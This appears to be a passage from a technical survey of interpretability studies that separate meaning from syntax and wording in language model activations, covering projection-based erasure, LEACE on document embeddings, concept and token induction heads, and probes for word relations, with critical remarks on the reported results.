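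The dataset starts with 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words, which Gemini wrote to fit 96 part-of-speech templates. Each sentence has a "syntax twin" with the same template but an unrelated meaning, an English paraphrase with a different structure, and translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | We must carefully observe the rules |
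| Syntax twin | We can barely see the stars |
| Paraphrase | The rules must be followed with care |
| Spanish translation | Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas |

Language models wrote the twins, paraphrases and translations, and proficient speakers checked at least 50 translations in each language. The twins share about 10% of their words with the originals, while the paraphrases can share up to 65%, so word overlap may explain some of the similarity between paraphrases.

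The meaning vector T is the average activation of the six translations. The syntax vector S is the average activation of at least five other sentences with the same template. To remove syntax from a sentence's activation X, the researchers calculated

X′ = X − [(X·S)/(S·S)] S

and they used T in place of S to remove meaning. This is the same projection as in the simplest eraser, with an average in place of a probe's direction. Subtracting the whole vector T would be a mistake. If a sentence and its paraphrase both had almost nothing along T, the subtraction would add −T to both and make them look more alike. Acevedo and colleagues saw this happen when they subtracted the activation of a Spanish translation.

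To measure the effect, they compared how two sets of sentences are arranged. For each original, they found the nearest other original, and then checked how close the paraphrases of those two sentences were to each other. The score is

similarity = 1 − (r₁ + r₂)/N

where N is the number of sentences, r₁ is the average rank among the paraphrases of pairs that are nearest neighbours among the originals, and r₂ is the same with the two sets reversed. With 2,000 sentences and average ranks of 100, the similarity is 0.9. If the two arrangements are unrelated, the ranks average about 1,000 and the similarity is 0. A high score therefore means that the two sets have similar arrangements, which is not quite the same as each sentence being close to its own paraphrase.

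### Results by layer

Each sentence was represented by the activations of its last few tokens, either concatenated, which preserves word order, or averaged. The similarity between originals and syntax twins was above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3 with concatenated activations, and lower but still above 0.4 with averaged ones.

Paraphrase similarity changed much more with depth. It was low in the early layers, where different words and structures still keep paraphrases apart. It was high in the middle layers and didn't clearly fall until the last layer. Averaging the tokens raised the similarity. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar peak in the same model for much longer translated sentences from novels. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found that versions of a text in different English dialects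 start far apart, converge in the middle layers and separate again near the output.

Removing a sentence's own meaning vector strongly reduced paraphrase similarity, mainly in the middle layers. Removing its syntax vector took away much of the similarity between syntax twins. As a control, the researchers removed mismatched vectors, taken from other sentences or templates, which generally had less effect. But for syntax with joined tokens, removing mismatched vectors had a strong effect in the middle layers. The researchers don't explain this, but it may be because all activations share a large common component. They mention subtracting that component before the probe tests, but not before these, and removing a syntax vector that still contained it would take some of it out of every sentence.

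Removing meaning barely changed the similarity between syntax twins, and removing mismatched meaning vectors had about the same effect. But removing syntax clearly reduced paraphrase similarity, especially in the middle layers. This reduction was smaller than the one from removing meaning, but larger than the one from removing a mismatched syntax vector.

The main patterns also appeared in two much smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B, although Gemma's paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier and then dropped sharply. In the middle layers, the meaning and syntax vectors together accounted for at most about 40% of an activation's squared length. The rest may include information about meaning and syntax that a single average can't capture.

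### What the asymmetry could mean

Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing meaning leaves a sentence's grammatical structure intact, while removing syntax can also remove information that meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. Without that information, "The company sued its former lawyer" would be hard to distinguish from "The former lawyer sued the company."

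However, their probe tests don't show this asymmetry. In one test, a linear classifier predicted each sentence's template. The other test counted a sentence as a success if its paraphrase was among the three sentences closest to it in the whole set. The table gives the percentage of successes at each model's best layer, from single runs.

| Model | Test | No edit | Meaning removed | Syntax removed | Mismatched meaning | Mismatched syntax |
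|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Template | 85 | 85 | 10 | 85 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Paraphrase | 85 | 66 | 90 | 83 | 85 |
| Qwen2-7B | Template | 82 | 82 | 1 | 82 | 79 |
| Qwen2-7B | Paraphrase | 91 | 66 | 92 | 88 | 90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Template | 86 | 86 | 1 | 85 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Paraphrase | 55 | 42 | 64 | 53 | 54 |

Removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find in all three models. This is as expected, because the paraphrases differ in structure by design, so structural information makes them look less alike. The table also shows a double dissociation, in which removing meaning hurts performance on the paraphrase test but not the template test, and removing syntax does the reverse. These results only show what the activations contain, since no model ran on the edited vectors.

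The two measures of meaning may disagree because the neighbour-rank score can also reflect syntax. ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, and it may have tended to rewrite all sentences of one template in the same way, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. If so, originals that shared a structure would have paraphrases that also shared one, and the two sets would be arranged similarly partly because of grammar. Removing syntax from the originals would then lower the score even if their meaning were untouched. A researcher could check this by counting how often paraphrases of same-template sentences share a template. Without that check, the asymmetry is weak evidence that meaning depends on syntax in these models.

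### How this differs from erasing a labelled concept

LEACE applies the same edit to every activation, including new, unlabeled ones. Acevedo and colleagues' method removes a different direction for each sentence, so the researcher must know the sentence's template or have its translations. But it can treat every sentence's meaning as distinct, which a single linear eraser can't do without removing too much.

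The edit has no equivalent of LEACE's guarantee, and it can even reveal the information it was meant to remove. After the edit, the dot product between a sentence's activation and its own template's vector is exactly zero, so anyone with the 96 template vectors could probably identify the template by checking which one gives zero. The template classifier couldn't exploit this because the researchers had trained it on unedited activations. It scored 1% and 10% after the edit, but a nonlinear probe trained on edited activations might do much better. Information about meaning certainly survived the edit meant to remove it from DeepSeek-V3's activations, since 66% of sentences could still be matched to their paraphrases, compared with about 0.2% by chance.

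Acevedo and colleagues measured similarities between vectors, but a retrieval experiment needs to test the model while it generates text. A researcher could translate a factual prompt, remove the resulting meaning vector while the model runs, and score the answer. But the translations of "Selma Kurz was employed in" all share the subject and the relation, so removing their meaning vector would probably make retrieval fail, as would erasing a label for each meaning. The comparisons would be removing the prompt's syntax vector and removing another prompt's meaning vector.

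*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that removing a subspace shared across languages made models forget the targeted facts in every language, while removing what was specific to one language caused forgetting only in that language. This behavioural result suggests that models keep some knowledge in a form that doesn't depend on the language of the question. The result isn't a double dissociation, because removing the shared part harmed retrieval in every language.

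### Removing source and language from document embeddings

*The Medium Is Not the Message* tested the reverse edit, using LEACE to remove a surface property from document embeddings and measuring whether documents with the same content became easier to match. Each embedding is a single vector for a whole text, produced by a model trained to place similar texts close together.

A surface property such as language can make a search by content return the wrong text. Suppose the first number in an embedding represents the content and the second the language. A German summary of case A is (1, 2), an Italian summary of case A is (1, −2), and a German summary of case B is (−1, 2). The dot product of the German summary of case A with the Italian summary is −3, and with the summary of case B it is 3, so a search that picks the highest dot product would return case B. If the second number is set to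 zero in all three embeddings, the products become 1 and −1, and the search returns the Italian summary of case A.

The study covered ten embedding models with 23 million to 560 million parameters. It used summaries of Swiss court decisions in three languages, summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources, and news articles about the same events in English and other languages. The table shows how often the closest document was the correct match for two of the models, E5-large, which is multilingual, and MiniLM, which is not.

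| Documents | E5-large before | E5-large after | MiniLM before | MiniLM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | 17.5% | 82.6% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Swiss cases, German and French | 30.0% | 85.2% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Swiss cases, French and Italian | 83.1% | 98.3% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 20.9% | 38.1% | 23.1% | 31.3% |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Oyez | 63.6% | 79.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% |
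| US cases, Oyez and Wikipedia | 48.9% | 79.2% | 62.3% | 74.7% |
| News, English and other languages | 43.6% | 59.2% | 15.0% | 27.7% |

With two languages, LEACE removes only one direction out of 1,024 in E5-large's embeddings. This raised the model's score on German and Italian cases from 17.5% to 82.6%. Removing a direction can't add information about the cases, so their content must already have been in the embeddings, obscured by the difference between languages. MiniLM's score on the same cases stayed near zero, probably because it had never represented German and Italian texts in a common form. The researchers fitted each eraser to the same documents they searched, but the labels gave only each document's language or source, so the eraser couldn't have learned which documents matched.

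Grouping documents by topic also improved. The researchers combined newspaper articles, summaries of bills and executive orders, which people had sorted into 21 policy topics, and clustered them with an algorithm. They measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. For bills and newspapers, removing information about the source raised purity in all ten models, for example from 38.0% to 54.9% in GIST-small. For executive orders and newspapers, purity in E5-large rose only from 27.3% to 28.3%.

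Removing a surface property helps most when that property dominates the embeddings. In the German and French court summaries, the direction with the most variation separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across the document-matching tests, matching improved more when the direction with the most variation held a larger share of the total (a correlation of 0.79).

Elsewhere the gains were often small. On 28 tests of finding a sentence's translation, 15 scores changed by less than 0.01. *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used LEACE as a baseline for multilingual search, with mixed results. *The Medium Is Not the Message* suggests that erasure may help less when matching a short query to a document than when matching two documents.

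*Steering beyond Language* (2026) removed a language-sensitive subspace from LLaMA 2 7B embeddings, which substantially improved matching across languages on three benchmarks. As a check, it also strengthened the same subspace, and all three scores got worse. This suggests that the gains did not come from disturbing the embeddings in general.

These results mean that a low similarity score between two paraphrases is weak evidence that a model has failed to capture their shared meaning, because a strong surface signal can produce the same score. They are also consistent with the DeepSeek-V3 probe test, in which removing syntax made paraphrases easier to find. However, erasing a document's source may also remove some content, because newspapers and bills tend to cover different topics.

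### Directions that stay stable under paraphrase

An alternative to averaging sentences is to look for directions in which a sentence's activation changes very little when the sentence is reworded but a lot when its meaning changes. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong did this with nine models of 4 to 16 billion parameters in *Invariant Features in Language Models* (May 2026). They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an anchor, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with different meanings. For the anchor "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?", and the sentences with different meanings include questions about France's currency and South America's longest river.

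They used half of each group to find the directions and the other half for testing. For a direction v, they calculated

λ = (vᵀCv)/(vᵀPv)

λ is the average squared movement along v when the meaning changes, divided by the same average for paraphrases. If these averages are 8 and 2, λ is 4. The 32 directions with the highest λ form the "invariant" part of the activation, and everything else is the "nuisance" part. In an example from Llama, λ generally increased with depth.

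The main test measured the difference between the average activations of two groups, such as questions about France and questions about cats. Only about 1% to 2% of this difference's squared length lay in the nuisance part, which suggests that almost all the difference in meaning lies along the 32 directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions with the most overall variation, left roughly 30% to 70% of the squared length outside its 32 directions.

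Those figures are hard to reconcile with the method. Each fit uses only ten sentences with changed meanings, so at most ten directions can have a λ above zero, and the other 22 are arbitrary. PCA on the same 21 sentences, including the anchor, needs 20 directions to cover every difference between them, so its 32 directions should include the ten useful ones and leave about as little outside. Either the fit used more data than the paper describes, or the large gap between the two methods has another explanation.

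In a second test, Dasgupta and colleagues did run the rest of the model. They replaced one part of the anchor sentence's last-token activation with the same part from another sentence and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A value of zero means no change, and the ranges cover the nine models.

| Part replaced | From a paraphrase | From a changed sentence in the same group | From another group |
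|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.034–0.052 | 0.337–0.427 | 0.974–0.991 |
| Nuisance | 0.118–0.149 | 0.109–0.138 | 0.014–0.105 |

The top row fits the idea that the invariant part carries meaning, but the small change in output would be expected anyway. The researchers chose these directions because paraphrases barely differ along them, so taking this part from a paraphrase hardly moves the activation. A control edit of the same size would show whether the direction of the edit matters as well as its size. The bottom row shows that the nuisance part isn't simply wording, since replacing it has a similar effect whether or not the new sentence has the same meaning. The researchers acknowledge that this part probably still contains some information about meaning.

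They also tried 200 questions that require combining facts, such as which country Maya lives in if she lives in Brookfield and Brookfield is in Canada. Replacing the invariant part changed the model's predictions by 0.35 to 0.39 on average, depending on the layer, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the nuisance part. These scores measure how much the predictions changed, but not whether the model still answered "Canada".

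## Evidence from attention heads, similarity tests and word probes

Researchers have also separated meaning from wording without erasing a labelled concept, by switching off parts of a model, comparing activations for texts that share words but not meaning, or training probes on pairs of related words. The first method is the most useful comparison with erasure, because researchers measure what the damaged model can still write.

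### Heads that copy meanings and heads that copy tokens

The attention module in each layer contains several heads, which move information between tokens in parallel. Some of them, called induction heads, copy text from earlier in the prompt. Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and the word has already appeared once. When "w" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes "ax" more likely to come next. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy the whole word. They called these concept induction heads, and the previously known kind token induction heads.

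To find the concept heads, they wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens appeared twice. A name such as "waxwing" followed the first string, and only its first token, "w", followed the second. They also made corrupted prompts with nothing to copy, by replacing everything before the second string with other random tokens. They then took one head's output at the last random token of the intact prompt and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted one. The head's concept score is the average rise in the probability of "ax":

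concept score = P(ax, with the patch) − P(ax, without it)

The token right after the patched position is "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely one step later is probably carrying the whole word. The token score used random tokens in place of the name and measured the probability of the very next token. The researchers scored every head in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The two scores were unrelated or negatively correlated in each model, so few heads scored high on both.

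Next, they disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with their average outputs on ordinary text. The test prompts listed ten words and then most of a matching list, which the model had to finish. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the first. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
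|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

This is a double dissociation. Translation is worse without the concept heads than without the token heads, and the reverse is true for copying nonsense, so general damage to the model can't explain both results. The model can still copy English words after either edit because it can copy them by meaning or token by token.

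The result for the token heads was likely from the start, since Feucht and colleagues chose them for their ability to copy random tokens. The result for the concept heads is more informative, because these heads were chosen for copying names but also turned out to matter for translation and synonyms. The separation was weaker for single-token words and less clear in Pythia-6.9B, where disabling the token heads damaged the semantic tasks too. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Pythia's two kinds of head may not have fully separated because it trained on far less text than the other models.

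With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", reordered other phrases and dropped "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression. These are only examples, but they resemble the errors people make in deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. One patient read "canary" as "parrot", which suggests that he could still access the word's meaning but not its letters.

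The concept heads' outputs also work across languages. When the researchers moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word, Llama-2-7B tended to write "child" in Chinese. Moving the outputs of a different set of heads could change the language and keep the word, but only for some language pairs.

These results agree with the erasure test on DeepSeek-V3, in which removing meaning and removing syntax impaired different probes. They are stronger evidence in one respect, because the model generated text after the edit. But they cover only single words and copying within a prompt. To connect them to factual retrieval, a researcher could disable each set of heads and ask the model for the same facts in familiar and reworded prompts.

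### The two routes in newer models

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar routes in six newer models. A prompt might call a technician "he" and then a customer "she", and the model had to choose a pronoun for the technician. It could reach "he" by linking the pronoun to the technician, or "she" by repeating the most recent pronoun.

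Disabling 11 of the heads that carried the link cut OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 80% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads had no effect. Disabling 29 such heads in Qwen2.5-7B cut its accuracy from 88% to 30%. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped only from 100% to 96%, the same as when random heads were disabled.

The evidence for a separate token route is weaker. Disabling 72 token-copying heads lowered OLMo-2-1B's accuracy by 36 points, but disabling 72 random heads lowered it by 22. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling a single token-copying head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Trinley and colleagues interpret this as competition between the routes, though such a large effect from one head doesn't fit their conclusion that token copying is spread over many heads. They also tested each set of heads only on its own kind of prompt, with 50 examples, so their results don't establish a double dissociation.

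*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), which studies how models use long novels, describes its findings as consistent with the two routes. Some heads copied what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Sometimes they correctly selected a different occurrence from the one whose preceding text best matched the current passage. The occurrence they selected then usually shared no preceding token with the current passage. This suggests that the heads select by content, but the evidence comes from observing the model's behaviour, not from disabling any part of it.

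### Word arithmetic

The weights of the two kinds of head can also be used to separate meaning from form in an activation. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, did this with Llama-2-7B. Each head has a matrix that determines what it reads from an activation and adds to the residual stream. They added up the matrices of the top 80 concept heads to get a matrix L, multiplied each word's activation by L, and tested analogies such as

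L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China) ≈ L(Beijing)

An analogy counted as correct if the right word was the nearest of all the words in that task. Accuracy was 80% with the concept matrix and 47% with the original activations. A matrix built from the token heads worked better when the analogy changed a word's spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Both matrices worked for plural nouns, which differ from singular nouns in meaning as well as spelling, but only the token matrix worked for verb endings such as "searches".

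Accuracy held up when they reduced the matrices to their 256 strongest directions, out of 4,096. Similarly, Grant and Wang found that facts were easier to identify after they kept only 20 directions that were stable under paraphrase. Much of the activation seems to interfere with comparing meanings. Neither experiment ran the reduced activations through later layers, so neither shows how the model would behave with only those directions.

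Some relations can't be represented by subtracting one activation from another. For opposites, "possible" minus "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" minus "possible", which is true only if the two words have the same activation. Paraphrases have the same problem. Both matrices also did worse than the sum of all the heads' matrices on comparatives and superlatives.

### Shared words and shared meanings

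Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the effects of form and meaning directly. They took 407 words with at least two distinct meanings and paired sentences in four ways:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and "bank" as a riverside |
| **Different words** | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

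They measured how similar the activations inside the model's MLPs were at the target word. In all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To measure the advantage of form over meaning, they calculated

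R = (S_form − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

where each S is the average similarity when the pair shares only form, only meaning, both or neither. R is positive when sharing a word matters more. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and it stayed above zero in every layer of every model.

This doesn't mean the models ignore meaning. The measurement was taken at the word itself, where its identity is the most direct information available. Most of the models also process text only from left to right, so at "bank" they had not yet processed any later words that would show which kind of bank it was.

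Ait Hou and Hwa then tried something close to erasure. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activation of its synonyms from the word's own average activation, which should leave mostly form. They then found the main directions in which these differences varied. Removing 20 of these directions reduced R from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. After they removed 50, synonyms had more similar activations than two uses of the same word.

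Some of this is unsurprising, because they chose the directions using the same contrast between words and synonyms that R measures. But the published figures list the similarity between uses of the same word as rising and the similarity between synonyms as falling, which would widen the gap. They match the reported narrowing for most of the edits only if both signs are reversed. If synonyms did become more similar, the result agrees with the erasure of language from document embeddings, where removing a few surface directions also made shared meaning easier to find.

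The researchers also disabled neurons and found mixed evidence that they play a causal role. They chose GPT-2 neurons that responded to one of a word's two meanings, A and B, and measured how disabling them changed perplexity on sentences using each meaning. Higher perplexity means worse prediction.

| Neurons disabled | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
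| Selective for B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Respond to both alike | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The first two rows form a double dissociation between two meanings of a word. The effect for meaning A is weak evidence, though, because disabling random neurons changed perplexity slightly more, in the opposite direction. The experiment also doesn't dissociate meaning from form, since it included no test that depended on form alone.

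### Probes for synonyms and antonyms

Synonymy is the closest word-level equivalent of paraphrase, and it seems to be hard to detect in activations. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, put pairs of words into sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and trained linear probes to identify the relation between them. The pairs came from WordNet, a database of English words, and no word appeared in both the training and test data.

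They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any one time. For each relation in Llama 3.1 8B, they removed the 256 features that the probe weighted most heavily, or added them to pairs with no relation. The table shows percentages. Its last two columns give the share of pairs that lost the correct label after removal and the net share that gained the target label after addition.

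| Relation of B to A | GPT-2, best layer | Llama 3.1, best layer | Label lost | Label gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 73 | 98 | 62 | 79 |
| More specific term | 64 | 84 | 41 | 75 |
| More general term | 56 | 75 | 35 | 69 |
| Synonym | 54 | 74 | 24 | 66 |

Antonymy was the easiest relation to detect. Synonymy was the hardest by this measure, but only narrowly in Llama, where its average across layers was higher than that for more general terms (72% against 66%). Spelling may have helped the probes detect antonyms, because many English pairs differ only by a prefix, as "likely" and "unlikely" do. A probe could learn to spot "un-" even if the training and test data shared no words.

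Removing the same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect, so the edits were specific to the features the probe used. But Diera and Scherp measured changes only in the probe's output, and they say this doesn't show an effect on the model's predictions. Tiwari and colleagues found that a probe can depend on features that matter little to the model's answers. The low score for synonyms does fit the small effect of LEACE on entailment in BERT, and is another sign that the linear signal for paraphrase may be weak.

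The probes were also sensitive to wording. When Diera and Scherp changed the sentence to "A occurs with B", average accuracy across Llama's layers fell from 72% to 47%, though accuracy at the best layers fell much less. This is another reason to fit and test an eraser on prompts of the same form.

Similarity tests can miss relations that probes detect. In GPT-2 and Llama, the average similarity between activations was almost the same for two synonyms as for a synonym and an antonym, except for a small difference at Llama's last layer. Someone using only a similarity test might have concluded that the models didn't distinguish the two relations, even though a probe identified antonyms in Llama almost perfectly.

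### Paraphrases against near-copies

Rizwan and colleagues tested whether similarity follows meaning when shared words point the other way. They used triplets from CounterFact and SugarCrepe++, each with an anchor A, a paraphrase P and a distractor D that resembles the anchor. A layer succeeds on a triplet if

d(A, P) < min[d(A, D), d(P, D)]

where d is the distance between two activations after scaling them to the same length. If A is 0.5 from P but only 0.3 from D, the layer fails. The success rate is the share of triplets that pass, and random distances would pass a third of the time.

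Rizwan and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with two embedding models. Llama and Gemma's scores often dipped around the middle layers and improved in the later ones. Instruction-tuned models scored nearly the same as their base versions up to about the middle layers, then improved faster, so instruction tuning seems to have changed mainly the later layers.

The embedding models' near-perfect scores on CounterFact are consistent with their results on captions, where they did fairly well when the main object changed but struggled with finer differences, such as whether a motorcycle is parked inside or outside a building. This suggests that training on similarity teaches a model to use the most obvious differences but doesn't remove the influence of shared words.

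Shared words cause many errors in the middle layers, even though probes have the most trouble identifying words there. A probe has to pick out one word from the whole vocabulary, but shared words can make two texts' activations similar even if the probe can't identify those words. In an erasure experiment, a poor score from a word-identity probe therefore doesn't show that wording has stopped affecting the activations.

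Shared words also affected how changes to stored facts spread. The researchers used AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method, to change 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B. They then asked the model about other subjects, whose facts should have stayed the same, in wording either close to the edit or very different from it. The model's top prediction changed for 56.6% of the similar prompts and 49.3% of the different ones. Words from edited facts appeared among the top 50 predictions for 8.5% of the similar prompts and 4.3% of the different ones.

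The difference is real but modest. Nearly half of the predictions changed even with very different wording, so most of the damage can't be due to shared words. The differently worded prompts were also written by a language model, so they may have been less natural. Still, the result agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that retrieval can depend on how a prompt is worded. A control for an eraser should therefore include prompts that share words with the target but concern a different fact.

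### Why the middle layers can look both good and bad at meaning

Acevedo and colleagues found that paraphrase similarity was strongest in the middle layers of DeepSeek-V3, while Rizwan and colleagues found that success against near-copies was often weakest around the middle. Differences in method could produce both results from the same activations, so they don't necessarily conflict.

The most important difference is the choice of distractors. Acevedo and colleagues compared each sentence with about 2,000 others, almost all on unrelated topics. Suppose a sentence's activation is 4 units from its paraphrase, 2 from a near-copy with a different meaning and at least 10 from every unrelated sentence. The paraphrase is the closest match if the near-copy isn't in the dataset, but in a triplet that includes both, the near-copy is closer. The activation can contain plenty of information about a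 sentence's topic and still not distinguish who did what to whom.

The similarity measures also differ. The neighbour-rank score used on DeepSeek-V3 depends only on distances within each set of sentences, so adding the same vector to every paraphrase would not change it. But a large enough vector would put every paraphrase farther from its original than a near-copy is, and every triplet would fail.

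The results also depend on which tokens the researchers used and how they combined them. Acevedo and colleagues used the last three tokens, either averaged or joined, and Rizwan and colleagues used either the average of all the tokens or the last token alone. When two captions contain the same words in a different order, their initial embeddings have the same average, and the averages differ only once the model changes each word's activation to reflect its context. Averaging all the tokens therefore biases the comparison towards the near-copy, though the last few tokens can also be the same in both captions.

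Differences between models may also explain some of the conflict. The results are closer for Gemma 3 12B, which both studies tested. The drop in Gemma's paraphrase similarity after its early peak might reflect the same weakness that Rizwan and colleagues saw.

For a direct comparison, a researcher could add near-copies to the DeepSeek-V3 sentences and calculate both scores at every layer, using the same tokens each time. The researcher could then remove each sentence's meaning vector and repeat the triplet test. If the success rate fell in the layers where it had been above chance, the vector would have contained some of the information that separates a paraphrase from a near-copy. If it didn't fall, the vector might represent little more than the sentence's general subject.
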